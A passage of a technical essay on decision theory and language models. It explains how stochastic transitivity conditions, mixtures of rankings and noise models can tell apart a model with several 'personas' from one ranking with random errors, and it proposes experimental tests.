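Researchers can at least examine and alter a language model's internals, which they cannot easily do with a diner's. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings they inferred from models' choices. They suggest looking for signs of these rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Finding them there would support premise 1, but it would not show that the model's own preference is what the rankings have in common.

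### What remains without unanimity

If we drop premise 3 and assume that the weights stay fixed, premises 1 and 2 still have a definite consequence. The model chooses at random among complete rankings, and, ties aside, the reasoning about thresholds gives a limit on its choice probabilities:

*P*(*x* over *z*) ≥ *P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − 1.

This is a claim about frequencies, and a model can satisfy it even if, at each draw, it follows a ranking that covers every pair of options.

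Evidence of incompleteness would have to come from behavior that random choice among rankings does not produce. For example, a model that is allowed to abstain might do so regularly when its personas disagree and rarely when they agree. Or a model might keep whichever of A and B it already has, but accept A+ in exchange for A. Either pattern would suggest that disagreement among the personas affects what the model does in a single run, as premise 3 requires. If the model instead answers confidently every time but gives different answers in different runs, its choices support at most a mixture of rankings.

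## What noise predicts and what a mixture of rankings predicts

How often a language model picks *x* over *y* can't show whether it draws on several rankings or has one ranking and makes random errors. With a third option *z*, each explanation limits how often the model can pick *x* over *z*, given how often it picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*.

Economists and psychologists use three standard conditions of this kind, known as stochastic transitivity. Suppose that *P*(*x* over *y*) and *P*(*y* over *z*) are both at least 1/2. Then *P*(*x* over *z*) must be

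- at least 1/2, under the weak condition;
- at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, under the moderate condition;
- at least the larger of the two, under the strong condition.

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the weak condition requires at least 0.5, the moderate condition 0.6 and the strong condition 0.8.

### Occasional slips

In the simplest noise model, an agent has one ranking without ties, follows it with probability *α*, and otherwise picks at random. Ok and Tserenjigmid call this the tremble model, as if the agent's hand shook at the moment of choice. Half of the random picks land on the better option anyway, so the agent chooses it with probability

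*α* + (1 − *α*)/2.

If *α* is 0.8, this is 0.9 for every pair, whether the options are almost equally good or far apart. The strong condition only just holds, because all three probabilities are the same.

In practice, errors are usually more common when the options are closer. According to *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology is that people judge more accurately as the difference between two stimuli grows. Similarly, a language model that picks A over D in 99 percent of runs but A over B in only 70 percent does not have a constant error rate.

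A mixture of two personas can produce the same choice probabilities as a single agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a model plays the Carer in 90 percent of runs and the Contrarian, who reverses the Carer's ranking, in the other 10 percent. The model chooses the Carer's favorite from any given pair with probability 0.9, as the Carer alone would with *α* at 0.8.

### The same noise for every option

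Other noise models give each option *x* a fixed score *u*(*x*) and add a random error. The agent picks whichever option has the higher total. In the Bradley-Terry model,

*P*(*x* over *y*) = *e*^*u*(*x*) / (*e*^*u*(*x*) + *e*^*u*(*y*)).

The odds of choosing *x* over *y* are then *e*^(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), so odds multiply along a chain. If the agent picks *x* over *y* at odds of 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75), and *y* over *z* at the same odds, it must pick *x* over *z* at odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.9).

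The equal-variance Thurstone model uses normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation *σ* for every option:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / (*σ*√2) ),

where Φ(*t*) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and *σ* = 1, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.92.

In both models, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores and rises with it. The same is true whenever the errors are independent and come from one distribution. This implies the strong condition. If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* at least half the time, then *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*z*). The score gap between *x* and *z* is then at least as large as either of the other two, so *P*(*x* over *z*) is at least as large as either of the other probabilities.

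An agent can satisfy the strong condition without its odds multiplying. Chawla and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model by letting the agent make some share of its choices by tossing a fair coin. If that share is 20 percent, the probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0.70, 0.70 and 0.82. Multiplying the new odds for the first two pairs would give a probability of about 0.84 for the third, so the Bradley-Terry formula no longer fits, although the agent still has only one ranking.

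A violation of the strong condition is more informative, but it happens in many settings that don't involve personas. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) recounts an example by the statistician L. J. Savage, which is the small-improvement test stated in probabilities. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Offering her the same bicycle with a bell doesn't help her decide, although she immediately picks it over the plain one. Suppose she picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time. The strong condition then requires her to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, but she is still undecided between them.

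The same pattern appears when the question has a correct answer. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85 percent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they chose each half the time. The strong condition would have required at least 85 percent in both of the first two comparisons. It failed because some pairs were harder to judge, not because the inmates had conflicting values.

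### Different noise for different options

Independent errors can also violate the strong condition if some options are noisier than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe the choices of language models with a Thurstone model that gives each option its own mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ).

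Suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Pair | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | 1 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| *y* over *z* | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| *x* over *z* | 2 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The strong condition requires *P*(*x* over *z*) to be at least as high as *P*(*y* over *z*), which is almost exactly 1. But *P*(*x* over *z*) is only 0.75, because the score of *x* varies a lot. The agent therefore violates the condition even though it has one fixed mean for each option and no personas.

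Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong condition. They define these models as having errors drawn from a single distribution, and the statement is correct for such errors. But they also present the work of Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the approach they are testing. The model in that work allows a separate variance for each option, so a violation of the strong condition does not rule it out.

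The separate-variance model does satisfy the moderate condition. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the standard deviation in the denominator. It behaves like a distance, in that *d*(*x*, *z*) is never more than *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*). If *μ*(*x*) ≥ *μ*(*y*) ≥ *μ*(*z*), it follows that

(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*z*)) / *d*(*x*, *z*) ≥ ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) + (*μ*(*y*) − *μ*(*z*)) ) / ( *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*) ).

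The right-hand side lies between the ratio for *x* and *y* and the ratio for *y* and *z*, as a driver's average speed over two legs of a trip lies between her speeds on each leg. The ratio for *x* and *z* is therefore at least the smaller of the other two, and the same holds for the probabilities.

He and Natenzon show that this argument covers a large class of models. Conversely, they show that any choice probabilities satisfying a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition can be written as an increasing function of the difference in utility divided by a distance *d*(*x*, *y*), which measures how hard the options are to compare. In Savage's example, the two bicycles are close together and the pony is far from both. The class includes Thurstone models with correlated errors, where *d*(*x*, *y*) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

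### A mixture of rankings

In a mixture of rankings, the agent draws a ranking *R* with probability *μ*(*R*) and follows it. Then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = the sum of *μ*(*R*) over all rankings *R* that put *x* above *y*.

The limit on these probabilities that followed from the reasoning about thresholds is known as the triangle inequality:

*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

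There is a limit in the other direction too. Take the comparisons *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, which form a cycle. Every ranking without ties agrees with one or two of these three comparisons, and never with all three or none. The average over any mixture of rankings therefore also lies between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ *P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) + *P*(*z* over *x*) ≤ 2.

The upper limit restates the triangle inequality, since *P*(*z* over *x*) is 1 − *P*(*x* over *z*). The lower limit is the same inequality for the reverse cycle.

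A mixture can violate even the weak condition. In the cycle that the Carer, the Scholar and the Trader produce with equal weights, the model picks A over B and B over C two thirds of the time each, but A over C only a third of the time. The triangle inequality holds with equality, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. This is true for any weights, because each persona agrees with exactly two of the cycle's three comparisons (A over B, B over C and C over A). The probabilities of these comparisons therefore always add up to 2, the highest sum any mixture of rankings can produce.

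Ignoring ties, such a cycle requires at least three rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that a mixture of two rankings with unequal weights satisfies the moderate condition. Such a mixture can still violate the strong condition. For example, if the model plays the Carer in 60 percent of runs and the Scholar in the rest, it picks A+ over A every time but picks each of them over B only 60 percent of the time.

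Besides the four human participants with cycles, Ok and Tserenjigmid found three who satisfied the weak condition but violated the moderate one. A mixture of rankings could explain their choices too. But each participant faced each pair only 20 times, and the analysis did not account for sampling error, so some of these violations could be due to chance.

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the pairwise probabilities exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) explain in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. With six or more options, further conditions are necessary. He and Natenzon give an example with six options that satisfies the moderate condition, and hence the triangle inequality, but that no mixture can produce. Some of the choices in the example are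 certain, and no ranking consistent with them can agree with more than one of three particular comparisons. The probabilities of those three comparisons could therefore add up to at most 1 in a mixture, but in the example they can add up to 1.4.

### When no fixed mixture fits

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, considers probabilities of 0.9 for *x* over *y*, 0.9 for *y* over *z* and 0.6 for *x* over *z*. All three are above 1/2, so they satisfy the weak condition, but they violate the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. As with the 90 percent threshold, a fixed mixture would have to put *x* above *z* at least 80 percent of the time.

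A single agent can produce these numbers if *x* and *z* are unusually hard to compare. Si illustrates this kind of difficulty with laptops. It is easy to choose between two that differ only in color, and much harder when they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage. In general, one can write

*P*(*x* over *y*) = *F*( (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / *c*(*x*, *y*) ),

where *F* is an increasing function and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the difficulty of the pair. If *c* can be any positive number, this formula fits exactly those probabilities that satisfy the weak condition.

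With normal errors, Si's numbers require *x* and *z* to be about ten times as hard to compare as *x* and *y*, or *y* and *z*. If difficulty behaved like a distance, *x* and *z* could be at most twice as hard to compare. The example therefore needs an obstacle that affects only the comparison between *x* and *z*. For a language model, that might be a confusing interaction between two descriptions in the same prompt.

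A violation of the triangle inequality rules out a fixed mixture of complete, transitive rankings, but personas could still cause the violation if their weights changed from question to question.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

The term "random utility model" refers to two families of models, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a result. Chawla and colleagues use it narrowly, for fixed scores plus independent errors drawn from a single distribution. He and Natenzon use it generally, for a probability distribution over rankings, which is a mixture of rankings.

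The general family can also be described as a fixed utility plus a random error, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) do in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They place no restriction on how the errors for different options are related, and they note that every member of the family can be written in this form when the set of options is finite. For example, one can set every fixed utility to 0 and let the "errors" be the ratings of a randomly drawn persona.

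Evidence against the narrow family does not rule out a mixture of personas, but evidence against the general family rules out every fixed mixture of personas with complete, transitive rankings. Every model in the narrow family satisfies the strong condition, while models in the general family can violate even the weak one. Song and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the general family the "mixture model of transitive preference".

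### Why passing the triangle test does not favor personas

Independent noise on each option is itself a mixture of rankings. Once the agent has drawn an error for every option, the total scores put the options in order, so each draw of the errors is also a draw of a ranking. In the example with means of 2, 1 and 0, only the score of *x* varies much. It ends up above the score of *y* in about 63 percent of draws, between those of *y* and *z* in 12 percent, and below both in 25 percent. The probabilities are the same as for three personas with these weights and rankings:

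| Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 63% | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 12% | *y*, *x*, *z* |
| 25% | *y*, *z*, *x* |

The pairwise probabilities are the same whether the agent keeps the same errors for several questions or draws new ones each time. Only a test that looks at several answers together could detect the difference. Every independent-noise model therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, as does every fixed mixture of personas. A violation of the inequality counts against both, but satisfying it cannot favor personas over independent noise.

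Adding errors to the personas doesn't remove this limit. In the model of Chawla and colleagues, the agent draws one of several sets of scores, then either makes a noisy choice according to the Bradley-Terry formula or tosses a coin. Each of these steps can be written as a mixture of rankings, so the whole model can be too, and it therefore cannot produce probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

The test is also lenient. According to Si's calculations, three probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy the triangle inequality about 67 percent of the time, the weak condition 75 percent, the moderate condition 50 percent, and the strong condition 25 percent.

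Several explanations can fit the same data on snack choices. In an experiment by John Clithero that Si reanalyzes, participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent. This violates the strong condition. One possible explanation is that KitKat and fruit snacks may be hard to compare. Si also finds a mixture of four rankings that gives exactly these numbers, with 39 percent of people liking fruit snacks best. A separate-variance Thurstone model fits as well, with means of 0.28 for KitKat, 0.20 for M&M's and 0 for fruit snacks, and standard deviations of 0.057 for each chocolate and 1 for the fruit snacks.

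Even a cycle does not prove that there are personas. Suppose *x* always scores 2, *y* scores 3 with probability 40 percent and otherwise 0, and *z* independently scores 2.5 with probability 60 percent and otherwise −1. Then *x* beats *y* 60 percent of the time, *y* beats *z* 64 percent, and *z* beats *x* 60 percent. The cycle depends on asymmetric noise, since with symmetric errors an option with a higher fixed score wins at least half the time. More generally, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that one can infer nothing about preferences from choice frequencies without some assumption about the noise. In this example, *z* usually beats *x* even though its average score is only 1.1, compared with 2 for *x*.

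Applying the small-improvement test to both options can sometimes distinguish personas from independent noise. Suppose a model plays the Carer and the Scholar equally often. It always picks A+ over A and B+ over B, because both personas do. But it picks A+ over B, and B+ over A, only half the time.

Independent errors of any shape can't produce this pattern. If A+ always beats A, there must be a score that A never exceeds and A+ never falls below. The same is true of B and B+. If the dividing score for A is at least as high as the one for B, A+ never scores lower than B. Otherwise, B+ never scores lower than A. So one improved option should always beat or tie with the other plain option. With independent normal errors, the prediction is just as strong when choices are not quite certain. If the model picks A and B equally often and each improved option beats its plain version 99 percent of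 the time, at least one improved option must also beat the other plain option at least 99 percent of the time.

Correlated errors can produce the same pattern as personas, for example if one large error affects both A and A+ and another affects both B and B+. Uncertainty about how good bicycles are would affect both of Savage's bicycles. The double test can therefore rule out independent noise, but it can't show that the correlation comes from personas.

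### Which observations exclude which models

The numbers in the table are the exact probabilities of *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z*. A researcher with a limited number of answers would also have to allow for sampling error.

| Observation | Excluded | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities differ between pairs (0.75, 0.75, 0.90) | Slips at a constant rate | Bradley-Terry; a mixture of rankings |
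| Odds do not multiply (0.70, 0.70, 0.82) | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with coin tosses; a mixture of rankings |
| Strong condition fails, moderate holds (0.63, 1.00, 0.75) | Slips; Bradley-Terry; equal-variance Thurstone | Separate-variance Thurstone; a mixture of rankings |
| Moderate condition fails, weak condition and triangle inequality hold (0.90, 0.70, 0.65) | All of the above noise models, including separate-variance Thurstone | Pair-specific difficulty; a mixture of rankings |
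| Weak condition fails, triangle inequality holds (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | All of the above noise models; pair-specific difficulty | A mixture of rankings |
| Weak condition holds, triangle inequality fails (0.90, 0.90, 0.60) | Every independent-noise model; every fixed mixture of rankings | Pair-specific difficulty; personas whose weights change between questions |
| A+ always beats A and B+ always beats B, but A+ and B, and B+ and A, each win half the time | Slips; every independent-noise model | Correlated errors; a mixture of rankings |

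## Designing a test that separates personas from noise

How often a model picks one option over another cannot rule out correlated errors, which can look like personas even when a researcher improves each option in turn. Chawla and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, which fitted several rankings to models' answers to one comparison at a time. Four other kinds of data could help: pairs of answers from the same conversation, ratings from named personas, choices between lotteries, and answers to questions that let the model abstain. Abstentions would help answer a slightly different question, which is whether disagreement among the personas leaves the model undecided.

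### Two answers from the same conversation

Suppose that a model is equally likely to speak as the Carer or the Scholar throughout a conversation, and that each persona gives its own view 90 percent of the time. A researcher asks two questions that divide them. One offers A or B, and the other, on an unrelated topic, offers X or Y. The Carer prefers A and X, and the Scholar prefers B and Y. The probability that the model picks both of the Carer's favorites is

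½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The second term covers conversations in which the Scholar slips twice. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these probabilities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.41 |

On either question alone, the model appears to choose between the two options at random with equal probability. A model with a single ranking in which A ties with B and X ties with Y looks the same if its errors on the two questions are independent, but it gives every combination of answers a probability of 0.25. The correlation between the two answers is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64 for the personas and 0 for the single ranking.

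About 100 conversations are enough to see the difference. The personas produce matching answers (A with X, or B with Y) in about 82 of them, and independent answers match in about 50. If a researcher infers a link whenever at least 64 pairs match, she will wrongly infer one about 0.3 percent of the time when the answers are independent, and she will almost never miss personas like these.

Weaker personas require more data. If the Carer has weight *w* and each persona gives its own view with probability *r*, the probability of picking both A and X exceeds its value under independence by

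*w*(1 − *w*)(2*r* − 1)².

With equal weights and *r* at 0.7, the correlation is 0.16. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level then needs about 240 conversations for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If *r* is 0.9 but the Carer has a weight of 0.98, the correlation is 0.12 and the same test needs about 400. If a chatbot plays one character nearly all the time, a test with too few conversations could therefore miss its other personas.

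Answers from separate conversations do not contain this information, however many a researcher collects. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give the example of a survey about satisfaction and happiness. A simulation can match the share of people who are satisfied and the share who are happy without reproducing the tendency of satisfied people to be happy. They trained one version of a Qwen model to answer questions from a European survey of values separately and another to answer them in sequence. They then computed Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely people's answers to related questions go together, which can be at most 1. On new groups of questions, alpha differed from the human value by an average of 0.36 for the separate answers and 0.08 for the sequential ones, although the separate answers came closer to the human shares for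 individual questions.

The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, and evidence on how steadily models play assigned personas is mixed. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in repeated conversations. The assigned persona accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in symptom scores, and differences between repeated conversations for about 7 percent. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found less consistency when they tried to make simulated survey respondents more varied. When they raised a Qwen model's temperature, added life stories or told it to avoid stereotypes, its personas were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as people who answered the same questions ten days apart.

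The two questions should also be asked close together. *Persistent Personas* (2025) reports that the typical phrases of an assigned persona become rarer as a dialogue gets longer, while those of the model's default character become more common.

### Ruling out copied answers

A model can see its first answer when it gives the second, so it might just repeat the first. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave them advice from a fictitious second model, and then asked again. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it could not see its first answer, but only 13.1 percent when it could.

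Copying does not fully explain this. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own answer 8.8 percent of the time. However, a model may copy more often on a question that divides its personas, because it cannot check its answer the way it can check whether a number is even.

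This confound is harder to remove from a language model than from a person. Someone who forgets her first answer may still be in the same mood when she gives the second. A model that answers without private reasoning can carry its first answer forward only through the text. Deleting that answer would break the link between the two answers, whether it came from a persona or from copying.

Planting an answer is more informative if the researcher also varies how much the answer reveals about the speaker. When A appears with no explanation, the Carer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the model should pick X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the researcher instead adds that a coin toss decided the first answer, A reveals nothing about the speaker, and the probability of X should stay at 0.5. A model that merely copies should lean toward X in both cases.

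Varying the order of the options and questions provides another check. A model without personas might answer the second question half the time by copying the option number it chose in the first. If A and X are both option 1, this copying links the two choices. The link disappears if X is option 2 in half of the conversations.

Changing the order of the questions can reveal copying even when the options keep their numbers. Suppose this model picks A 70 percent of the time when A's question comes first, and X 50 percent of the time when X's question comes first. If X's question comes second, the model picks X with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6. In a fixed mixture of personas, the frequency of X is the same in either position, as long as asking the other question first does not make some personas more likely.

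Asking about unrelated topics makes it less likely that one error will affect both answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a link between them comes from a persona. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed the color of phone case the model chose for that user. A taste for risk and bright orange may go together in a coherent character, or the model may associate both with intensity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the suspected personas prefer.

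### True-and-error models

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. In the true-and-error models that Michael Birnbaum has developed, a person has one set of true preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes makes mistakes in reporting them. Her true preferences can change between blocks. If she truly prefers A in a proportion *p* of blocks and makes an error with probability *e*, the probability that she picks A both times the question appears in a block is

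*p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*².

When *p* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, this is again 0.41. The test of joint answers in effect applies a true-and-error model in which each block is a conversation and each set of true preferences belongs to a persona.

Repeating a question within a block reveals the error rate. When *e* is 0.1, the two answers conflict with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whatever the value of *p*. The model also predicts that A followed by B is as common as B followed by A, so a clear difference between the two would count against the model. With a language model, the researcher would have to reword the question and vary the option numbers, because the first answer stays in the context however many other questions come in between.

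Birnbaum studies patterns of answers mainly because frequencies for single pairs can hide intransitive preferences. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 60 percent of blocks, and the reverse in the other 40 percent. Each preference in the first cycle then has a frequency of 0.6. The three frequencies add up to 1.8, which satisfies the triangle inequality, although the person's preferences are never transitive. A researcher who put all three questions to a model in the same conversation would see the cycles.

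Researchers who analyze single-pair frequencies have replied that studying patterns takes much more data. *Individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data* acknowledges that existing methods need many answers to be reliable and offers more efficient ones. Collecting enough answers is easier with language models, because a researcher can run thousands of conversations without participant fatigue.

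### Predictions from named personas

A link between answers suggests that something persists through a conversation, but it doesn't identify the persona. To identify it, researchers can record the model's choices as it plays each persona, as Gilg and colleagues did, and then ask the same questions without a persona prompt. If the model then draws on these personas, its answers should be stable on pairs of options where the personas agree and vary where they disagree.

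Unstable answers alone would not be enough, because a single noisy ranking also produces them when two options are nearly tied. The persona account needs to predict how the frequencies fit together. Suppose that the model may speak as the Carer, the Scholar or the Trader, that each gives its own view 90 percent of the time, and that the researcher does not know their weights. If personas with a total weight of *w* prefer an option, the model picks it with probability

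0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

If the unprompted model picks A over B 66 percent of the time, the personas that prefer A have a combined weight of 0.7, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Only the Scholar prefers B, so the Scholar's weight is 0.3. If the model picks B over C 74 percent of the time, the same calculation gives the Trader a weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the Carer. Only the Carer prefers A to C, so the model should pick A over C with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

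A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same two frequencies instead predicts a probability of 0.85 for A over C. The odds are about 1.94 for A over B and 2.85 for B over C, and multiplying them gives odds of 5.5 for A over C. In 100 answers to this third question, the researcher should see A about 85 times under the Bradley-Terry model, compared with about 50 times under the other account.

Besides fixing the list of personas in advance, researchers should test predictions only on pairs that they did not use to estimate the weights. They can also shuffle each persona's ratings among the options, so that the Carer's rating of A is assigned to some other option, and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled ratings predict the model's choices just as well, the original ratings did not improve the predictions.

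A prompted persona may also exaggerate the one the model would otherwise play. Bang and colleagues gave three models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, including their political party. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated respondents as among the human ones. Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human answers. A researcher who relied on ratings from such personas would expect disagreement on too many pairs.

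More detailed prompts do not reliably solve this. Ren and colleagues told models that a user had no particular preference about an unrelated attribute such as color. Changing the user's attitude to risk or waiting still noticeably shifted the unrelated choice in 37.7 to 76.3 percent of test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference, for example for muted colors, reduced this share to at most 3.6 percent. A researcher can therefore hold an unrelated taste constant by specifying it, but can't count on a model to keep it neutral.

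### Diluting both options

Choices between lotteries provide a test that does not require a list of personas. The test replaces A and B with lotteries that each give the original option with probability *α* and C otherwise. This multiplies each persona's difference in expected utility by *α* without changing its sign, so any persona that maximizes expected utility makes the same choice as it did between A and B. If the personas' weights stay the same, the mixture picks the first option as often as before.

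With a single utility function and Bradley-Terry errors, dilution reduces the utility gap while the noise stays the same. If the original gap is 2, the probability of picking the first option is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*α*)).

| Probability *α* of getting A or B | Mixture of expected-utility personas | One utility function with Bradley-Terry errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
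| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers to the original question and 100 at *α* = 0.25, the drop from 0.88 to 0.62 would be more than four times its standard error.

The prediction for personas comes from *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006), which gives the conditions under which random choices between lotteries could come from a distribution over expected-utility functions. Mixing every option with the same lottery in the same proportion must leave the choice frequencies unchanged, and small changes in the proportions of a mixture must never make those frequencies jump. Adding an option must never make an existing one more popular, and an option strictly between others on offer must never be chosen.

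That last condition suggests another experiment, in which the language model chooses among A, B, and a coin toss between them. A persona that prefers one of the two options to the other also prefers it to the coin toss, so without ties or errors, a mixture of such personas never picks the coin toss. In the Bradley-Terry model extended to three options, the coin toss has a utility halfway between those of A and B, and an agent whose utilities for A and B differ by 2 picks it 24 percent of the time.

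Gul and Pesendorfer also show that if ties have probability zero, choice frequencies from all finite sets of lotteries determine the distribution of utility functions, apart from each function's zero and unit. Choice frequencies from pairs alone are not always enough. An equal mixture of the Carer and a persona with exactly opposite ratings picks each option in any pair half the time, and so does an equal mixture of the Scholar and the Scholar's opposite. But when offered A, B and C together, the first mixture picks only A or C, while the second picks only A or B.

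A stable frequency under dilution does not prove that a model contains personas, because an agent with one ranking and a constant rate of slips would also stay at 0.88. A model might also disregard the chance of C that both lotteries share and answer the original question again. Researchers can make the shared part less obvious by starting with an option that already includes some chance of C. For example, if an 80 percent chance of A and otherwise C replaces A, the choice at *α* = 0.25 is between a 20 percent chance of A and a 25 percent chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases.

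A falling frequency does not exclude personas either, because personas can make errors. Suppose personas with a total weight of 0.8 prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and every persona has a utility gap of 2 and makes Bradley-Terry errors. The model then picks A 73 percent of the time, and dilution at *α* = 0.25 reduces this to 57 percent.

Personas that imitate people may not maximize expected utility. In many experiments, people choose a safe option over a risky one but reverse their choice when both options' chances of paying out are cut by the same factor, a pattern known as the common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite a review in which 78 percent of 143 studies found results consistent with it. They also warn that the usual test, which compares paired choices, is biased against expected utility theory when choices are noisy.

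The single noisy utility function in the table shows why. If A is the safe option, then at *α* = 0.25 the agent picks A and then the diluted version of B with probability 0.88 × 0.38 = 0.33, but picks B and then the diluted version of A with probability only 0.12 × 0.62 = 0.07. Switches away from A are more than four times as common, although the agent's utility function never changes. Experiments that ask people to value the lotteries rather than choose between them have found little support for a systematic effect.

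Researchers can check for such violations by also putting the diluted questions to each prompted persona. They could reuse materials from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on independence and the other axioms of expected utility theory. They would also be wise to mention C in the undiluted question. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two shifted many models' odds between those two. Merely mentioning an extra prize might have a similar effect.

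### Permission to abstain

All the experiments so far force the model to choose. If a question also allows the answer "depends", a model that is undecided because its personas disagree should give that answer mainly on disputed pairs.

A single noisy ranking could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model has one utility function with logistic errors, and abstains whenever the two options' scores, including errors, differ by less than 1. It will abstain most often when the options have equal utility. Adding an improved option can help distinguish this noise from a disagreement between personas. Let A and B be equally good on the model's scale, and let A+ be 2 points better than A, so that the model chooses A+ over A in 88 percent of forced choices. On a single scale, A+ must also be 2 points better than B. But if the Carer and the Scholar disagree about which of A and B is better, they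 may still disagree about A+ and B.

| | One scale: forced choices of the first option | One scale: abstentions | Disputed: forced choices of the first option | Disputed: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| A+ or B | 88% | 22% | 50% | 46% |

The 46 percent rate for the disputed pair is an assumption that makes the first row the same under both accounts. The test is whether the rate falls when A+ replaces A.

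Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models. In moral dilemmas where the values conflicted, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still picked a side, while Mistral models with 8 billion parameters nearly always gave neutral answers.

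If a model always abstains, researchers can't tell which pairs are difficult for it. The differences between model families also suggest that abstention depends partly on how developers train a model to handle sensitive questions. Researchers should therefore compare abstention rates on disputed and undisputed pairs within one model, instead of treating a high overall rate as evidence of incomplete preferences.

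The abstentions in this study were not simply random. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values twice for each model, once from its direct comparisons and once from its forced choices in the dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better when they allowed neutral answers in the direct comparisons and then excluded them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained.

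This suggests that models abstained mainly where their preferences were weak. But a preference can be weak because the options are nearly tied, because the answer depends on missing facts, or because personas disagree, and removing weak comparisons would improve the correlation in all three cases. The experiment also used deterministic decoding, so it could not show whether models abstained on the same pairs for which their forced answers varied between runs.

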